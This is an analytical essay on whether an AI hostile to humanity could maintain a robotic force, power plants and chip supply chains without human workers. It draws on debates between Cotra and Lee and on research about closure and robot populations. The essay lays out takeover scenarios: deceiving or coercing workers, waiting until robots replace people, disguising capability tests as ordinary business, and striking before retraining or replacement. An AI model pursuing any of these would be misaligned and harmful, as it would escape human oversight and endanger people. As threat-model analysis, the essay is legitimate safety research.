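1. A robotic force needs continual repair, parts and energy.
2. Machines could not supply these for themselves in the period that matters.
3. Humans would not supply them to a hostile AI.
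4. Seizing and keeping control would take longer than the force could last without support.
5. The force would therefore decay before it could hold power.

How much each premise matters depends on the AI's goal. If the AI killed everyone, it would have no human helpers, so the argument would rest mainly on whether machines could maintain themselves. The argument would also need people to refuse to work if the AI ruled over them instead.

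### Who has made the argument

AI Impacts' *A TAI which kills all humans might also doom itself* (TAI stands for transformative AI) responds to a scenario from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, in which everyone on Earth dies in the same second. Nobody would run the power plants, replace broken parts or make new chips. Much of the knowledge behind chipmaking exists only in engineers' minds, so an AI that killed everyone without first testing whether it could rebuild the supply chain would be risking its own survival. The argument assumes an AI with long-term goals, but AI Impacts points out that an AI without them would also have less reason to kill everyone.

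Economics from the Top Down's *No, AI Does Not Pose an Existential Risk to Humanity* (2023) argues that machine minds depend on a body that humans maintain, and that only eons of evolution have ever produced a body that sustains itself. But an AI would not need a single body that could do this. The economy as a whole keeps building new factories, although no factory today can reproduce itself.

In an earlier essay for his newsletter, Understanding AI, Lee argued more narrowly that few if any robots could fix overhead power lines or underground fiber-optic cables, drive delivery trucks or replace failing servers.

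In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, RAND scientist Michael Vermeer lists four things an AI would need to cause human extinction: that objective, control of key physical systems, the ability to persuade people to help while hiding its actions, and the ability to keep operating without human support. Vermeer's team concluded that an attempt would fail without all four, but that someone could plausibly create an AI that had them, including independence from human support.

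### Keeping the data centers and the grid running

The best-established premise is that a robotic force needs continual support. Its weapons need this support, and so do its data centers, unless each machine does all its computing on board.

A data center turns nearly all its electricity into heat. If the cooling stops, the servers can overheat and shut down within minutes. Pump seals leak, filters clog and backup batteries age, so someone has to replace them. The processors last longer, about five to seven years according to AI Impacts. If they failed at random after six years on average, a site with 10,000 of them would lose four or five a day at first. About 85% would still be working after one year and half after four.

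The power supply would probably fail sooner. The times in this table are rough estimates for plants that nobody inspects, repairs or refuels.

| Source of power | What could stop it | Time until serious trouble |
|---|---|---|
| Gas-fired plant | Pipeline compressors fail, or a safety system shuts the plant down | Days to months |
| Coal-fired plant | The coal pile runs out | Weeks to a few months |
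| Nuclear plant | A fault triggers an automatic shutdown, or the fuel runs down | Days to two years |
| Hydroelectric dam | Debris blocks the intakes, or a bearing fails | Weeks to years |
| Solar farm with batteries | Inverters, which convert the current, fail one by one | Years |

Transmission lines add a further weakness, because storms and falling trees can cut them at any time.

Software could take over the grid's control room, balancing supply and demand, sending power around broken lines and cutting off customers it did not need. Data centers used about 1.5% of the world's electricity in 2024, so an AI could let most of the grid fail and concentrate its repairs on a few plants.

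A robotic force could also run a data center without the grid. A solar farm with a peak output of 400 megawatts could supply a data center that draws 100 megawatts if the farm averaged a quarter of its peak. With enough batteries for nights and cloudy days, the site would need no fuel or long power lines. Its pumps and inverters would still fail, but a stock of spares might last for years if a robot or person could install them.

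The amount of equipment to maintain also depends on how much computing the AI needs. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) notes that the most capable systems rely on large data centers and on chips from very few companies, but this dependence would shrink if capable AI needed fewer resources. An AI could also survive a blackout as a copy on a disk, but someone or something would have to restore power before it could act again.

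### From a motor back to the mine

Spare parts eventually run out, so a force that had to last for decades would need to make its own. A production system's closure is the share of its parts, materials and energy that it can produce itself. Much of the research on closure concerns space, where anything a factory cannot make has to come from Earth. *Replicating systems concepts* (1982), a NASA study, proposed an automated factory on the Moon that could build copies of itself.

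*Space Development and Space Science Together, an Historic Opportunity* (2016) explains that at 80% closure, 20% of the mass of each new lunar factory would still come from Earth. For 100% closure, according to *Are self replicating machines feasible*, a factory must make all its components and all the tools used to make them.

Even a motor for a ground robot has a long supply chain. The copper for its wire goes from a mine through a smelter, a refinery, a wire mill and a plant that adds insulation. Its magnets contain neodymium, which chemical plants separate from very similar metals in hundreds of repeated steps. Other plants then make an alloy from the neodymium, grind it to powder, press it and bake it. The motor also needs a steel core and precisely ground bearings. Most of the machines that do this work contain motors of their own, along with pumps, sensors and chips.

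Chips are even harder to produce. A chip begins as high-purity quartz, which factories turn into silicon, slice into wafers and etch with circuits. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) finds that several stages depend on very few companies. The Dutch company ASML is uniquely important for the machines that print the finest circuits, and Taiwan's TSMC is central to making and packaging advanced chips. A few Korean and American firms supply the fast memory. These companies also rely on one another and on specialized suppliers abroad, so none of them could make an AI chip alone.

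Nearly full closure is vastly easier than full closure, as Metzger, Muscatello and colleagues (2016) point out in *Affordable, rapid bootstrapping of space industry and solar system civilization*. In their plan for a lunar industry, early generations of machines import all their electronics. Later ones make circuit boards but import the chips, and only the fifth generation makes chips. The plan would take about 20 years and as little as 12 tons of equipment from Earth. Metzger and colleagues call their assessment very rough, and it assumes large advances in robotics.

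Measuring closure by weight can mislead. A factory might make 99% of a robot by weight but not the controller chip, and the robot would not work without it. Because extra steel cannot replace missing electronics, *Sustained Habitation Beyond Earth* (2026) sets a separate condition for each essential class of equipment.

However, some of the hardest parts to make are easy to store. Suppose a force has 10,000 robots that last two years on average, and its factories can make everything except the controllers. Replacing worn-out robots takes 5,000 controllers a year, so a stock of 50,000 would last ten years, or longer if robots recovered controllers from wrecks. If the force doubled in size every year, the same stock would run out in about two years. A lack of controllers would stop a force from growing long before it stopped one from maintaining its size.

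An AI on Earth would also start with much more than a lunar colony would. The world economy already makes every kind of motor and chip, but it depends on human labor. An AI that captured this economy intact would need workers more than new kinds of factory. If the fighting destroyed a plant that had no substitute, the AI would need to replace the plant as well as find workers.

### How soon machines could do without people

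Cotra and Lee disagree about how soon machines could replace that labor. Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI is more likely than not within ten years, and she has written in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, that it might exist within five. Lee gives it less than a 10% chance within 20 years. His median estimate is 50 years, and he sees a 10% to 20% chance that it never happens.

Six years before the debate, Lee watched Starship's delivery robots carry lunches around a university and expected them to spread quickly. The company has grown, but its robots are still not everywhere. Lee suspects that repair work, other human labor and thin profits held them back. He expects it to take 10 to 20 years to go from a humanoid prototype with all the abilities of a human body to 100 million or more robots that are cheap and easy to repair.

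Cotra thinks that weak software limits today's humanoid robots more than weak bodies do. If so, better AI could make use of existing robots immediately. She would also extrapolate from a clear trend in production, as forecasters can with solar panels. If output doubled every year, it would grow from 10,000 robots a year to about 10 million in ten years.

Lee objects that production figures leave out durability. His example is a robot that must go back to the factory after a week because an elbow motor has worn out. In the long run, the number of working robots equals annual production multiplied by average working life. If factories made 10 million robots a year and each lasted five years, 50 million would be working at any time. If each lasted a week and nobody repaired them, the number would be about 190,000.

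Lee and Cotra also disagree about tacit knowledge, the skill that experienced workers have but cannot easily write down. Lee thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared but the machines and textbooks remained, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories. Cotra replies that companies would already have trained AI on much of this knowledge, because automating chip production would be profitable, and that a very capable AI could learn the rest by reading, experimenting and doing the work badly at first.

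Lee is less sure that further automation would be profitable. He argues that most routine work in chip factories is probably automated already, and that the remaining workers fix machines and deal with unusual problems. The incentive to automate may be even weaker for obscure suppliers further up the supply chain. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to do those jobs without a separate automation project for each.

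Lee's doubts about robot bodies fit the record of today's humanoids. That record is weaker evidence about robots ten years from now, because companies had little reason to build durable bodies while the software could not make good use of them. Cotra also thinks a superintelligent AI might avoid the need for humanoids by directing laboratory work that led to tiny, partly biological machines able to copy themselves. Lee accepts that a sufficiently intelligent AI would probably find some solution, but thinks it could take decades.

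*The Path to Self-Sustaining AI* (Yamakawa, 2024) lists 21 technologies that an AI would need to sustain itself, including self-repair, energy supply and hardware production. It concludes that complete self-sufficiency could take more than a century, though human help could make it much faster. This estimate is weak evidence because it relies on difficulty ratings that Yamakawa obtained by asking language models.

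### Adequacy, parity and supremacy

Machines will not stop needing people all at once. In another post for Planned Obsolescence, Cotra defines three thresholds by what would happen to an industry if its humans or its AIs disappeared. Modern farming has reached none of them, since yields might fall by more than 90% without tractors but would fall by 100% without people.

The table applies her definitions to a hypothetical factory that makes 1,000 robots a month with both humans and AI.

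| Threshold | Definition | Output without humans | Output without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not yet reached | Production stops without humans | 0 | 900 |
| Adequacy | AI can produce something without humans | 50 | 600 |
| Parity | Losing the AI does more harm than losing the humans | 400 | 300 |
| Supremacy | Production rises without humans | 1,050 | 50 |

Cotra applies the thresholds to AI research and to AI production, which includes chip factories, power plants and everything else that AI runs on. She thinks AI research is very close to adequacy, and expects it to reach parity a couple of years after that and supremacy within another year. The resulting AI could learn physical skills from far less data, so automating production would mainly require putting AI in enough places and building enough robots for it to control.

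Adequacy would not be enough to keep a force going. If 200 robots wore out each month, a factory that could make only 50 without people would fall behind by 150 a month. Zaccone, Tunstall and Ausubel (2026), in *When will androids outnumber humans?*, give a general condition for a robot population that builds its own members:

P = (r / δ) × e^(Ka)

Here r is the basic rate at which each robot contributes to making new ones, δ is the rate at which robots retire, a is the size of the robot population relative to a reference level, and K describes how productivity changes as that population grows. Robot-run production can expand the population only if P is greater than 1. If productivity per robot stays constant, K is zero, and robots that last two years on average must each make more than half a robot a year. People organize and run the factories that make today's humanoids, of which there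 were about 10,000 in 2025.

A population that passes this test could still fail all at once. *Sustained Habitation Beyond Earth* gives an example of two robots that repair each other. Cutting the repair time from 48 hours to six makes it eight times less likely that both are broken together. But if a shared fault, such as a software error, also has a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of stopping both, the faster repair makes losing both only 1.36 times less likely. Today people can restart robots that have all stopped, but a force without people would not have that backup.

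### How fast robot factories could grow

Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a rough research note, divides the change into three stages. In the first, AI directs human workers, for example by watching through their phone cameras and advising them as they work. Forethought estimates that this could raise physical output about tenfold. Individual workers would become twice as productive, organizations would become three times as productive, and the number of manual workers would double as people left office jobs.

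In the next stage, robots replace the workers and build more robots. Forethought thinks the robot population could initially double in about a year. One of its calculations starts from American manufacturers, which each year add value equal to about half the worth of their buildings and machines. If they put all of that value into more buildings and machines, they could double their capital in about two years. Better management by AI might halve that time. In the last stage, very small machines copy themselves within days or weeks.

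Wear would slow this growth. A robot population that would double in a year without losses takes about 3.6 years to double if its robots last two years on average. If they last an average of only one year, the population shrinks.

The estimate for robot factories also assumes that AI can already control robots as well as people control their own bodies. Lee doubts AI will be able to do this soon. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) predicts a relatively gradual start because people would have to help build the first general-purpose robots. During that period, an AI that fought humanity would be fighting the people it needed to build its robots.

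### Whether people would keep the machines running

An AI might still need people for physical work long after it stopped needing their expertise. Cotra asked Lee about a weaker milestone, in which people wearing cameras and earpieces do unskilled physical work under an AI's instructions. Lee thinks this would be possible a decade or more before robots could do everything at a reasonable cost, though he hopes people would not tolerate it.

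Cotra and Lee disagree about how many people a robotic force would still need. Cotra finds it plausible that millions of robots would need only thousands of people for the remaining jobs. Lee thinks it would be more like tens of millions, although he is unsure. A robot may do 99% of a task, but someone must be on site for the last 1%. For example, if the AI needs a mineral from a mine in Chile, a person must be at that mine.

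The number of people an AI would need depends more on how many places must be staffed around the clock than on the total amount of work. Staffing one place around the clock takes at least 4.2 people working 40 hours a week, so a supply chain with 10,000 such places would need about 42,000 people, and one with a million would need about 4.2 million. An AI that kept only a small part of the modern economy running could manage with fewer people than Lee suggests.

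Those people might not know whom they were helping. One of Lee's readers pointed out that an AI could earn money from remote work and hire contractors. Lee replied that this would not get it an army, because large factories need permits, officials would want to meet the people in charge, and workers would realize that they were building weapons. This is a good argument against the possibility of a secret weapons program, but it is less convincing for ordinary maintenance, because a technician who repairs a substation or a data center's cooling system does the same work whoever benefits from it.

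People might also keep the machines running because they need them. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) describes how institutions could come to depend on AI until people lost control of their future, without any sudden disaster. Workers who shut down the power supply to stop an AI would also shut down hospitals and water pumps. *Takeover Not Required*, from the AI safety research institute MIRI, argues that people will hand over crucial systems enthusiastically. AI systems could then use those systems to build power supplies and supply chains beyond human supervision.

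Coercion is less dependable. AI Impacts argues that an AI would need cooperation from everyone with the relevant skills, which is much harder than winning over a small group of its choosing. The AI might also face sabotage, as Iran's air force did. It could watch its workers more closely than Iran's officers could, but it would still need a way to check work it could not do itself.

The premise that people would refuse is therefore doubtful if the AI wants to rule. Human rulers have always depended on people they controlled, and Cotra thinks AI systems could plausibly keep firm control of the world while still needing humans for key physical tasks.

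### Weeks, months and years

Seizing control can take much less time than keeping it. Germany defeated France in six weeks in 1940 and then occupied much of the country for four years, with the help of French workers, railroads and factories. American forces reached Baghdad about three weeks after invading Iraq in 2003 but stayed in the country until 2011.

A stockpile of spare machines might be enough for the first few weeks. The table shows how many spares a force would need to keep 100 machines working if each failed after 50 days on average, as in the earlier model of a force without technicians.

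| Length of operation | No repair | Robots can swap modules | No repair, and enemy fire destroys as many as break down |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 days | 80 | 8 | 160 |
| 6 months | 360 | 36 | 720 |
| 1 year | 730 | 73 | 1,460 |
| 10 years | 7,300 | 730 | 14,600 |

Even a year's stock is conceivable with cheap ground robots, although someone would have to build and store it beforehand. After that, the force would need new production. A factory that made two robots a day could support 100 machines indefinitely without repairs, as long as its equipment kept working and its materials kept arriving. Neither condition is certain to hold, since even the F-35's suppliers, with willing workers and a functioning economy, cannot make some parts fast enough.

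The force also only needs to outlast its opponents. Human armies depend on fuel, parts and power too, and an AI that disrupted those supplies could win even while its own force was declining. However, a robotic force would probably use up its stock faster if many people resisted across a large area, because more machines would have to patrol for more hours a day.

In a reply to Vermeer's team, Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* argues that an AI would not need to hurry once people had lost control, since it could have billions of years to carry out its plans. That is true only if something maintains the AI for that long. If its power plants and robots are wearing down, it has only until its spare parts run out, unless people work for it or it learns to do their work itself.

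### An AI that waits

An AI that understood its dependence on people could avoid the problem by waiting until it no longer needed them. In *The AI Apocalypse Myth*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, one side argues that AI and humans live in symbiosis, so an AI that exterminated humans would also destroy itself. The other side replies that an AI could first have robots take over maintenance and power generation, then have them build a factory for more robots, and only then kill people.

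The argument therefore implies that an AI would need people for some time, but not that it always would. If Cotra's forecast is right, the protection this need gives people will probably be gone by the mid-2030s. By Lee's median estimate, it would last until the 2070s. The protection would end sooner against an AI that could rule using human labor than against one that meant to kill everyone.

Waiting might give people some warning. AI Impacts argues that an AI would have to test its ability to make chips and run a power grid before it relied on either, and that people could detect such tests more easily than deception about its goals. However, the AI might not need to run the tests in secret, because they would look like ordinary business if companies were already automating this work. Cotra expects AI companies and chipmakers to race to automate their own work because automation will be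 faster and cheaper.

Cotra wants someone to work out how many people each stage of AI production still needs and to track how that number falls. Lee would track how many humanoid robots there are, what they cost and how easily they can be repaired. Cotra expects that, even with good data, there will be a period when robots do most of the work and nobody is sure whether the few remaining people can be replaced.

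An AI might also be unable to wait, because its developers could discover its aims, retrain it or replace it with a newer model, or a rival AI could act first. If it expected to lose its chance within months, it might accept poor odds. The necessary wait might also be fairly short. In the LessWrong comments on *A TAI which kills all humans might also doom itself*, one reader suggests that a year or two of rapid self-improvement, with support from "deceived or unwise humans", might be enough for an AI to become independent.

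People could try to prolong this dependence. Yamakawa notes that humanity might deliberately delay self-sufficient AI to keep its bargaining power, but warns that if AI systems are meant to preserve themselves, the delay could entrench their conflict with people. One of Lee's readers proposed a ban on robots with human dexterity, and argued that inspectors could recognize a dexterous robot more easily than one with a hidden internet connection. Such a ban would have to cover every major country to work, and it would eliminate much of the economic value of robots.
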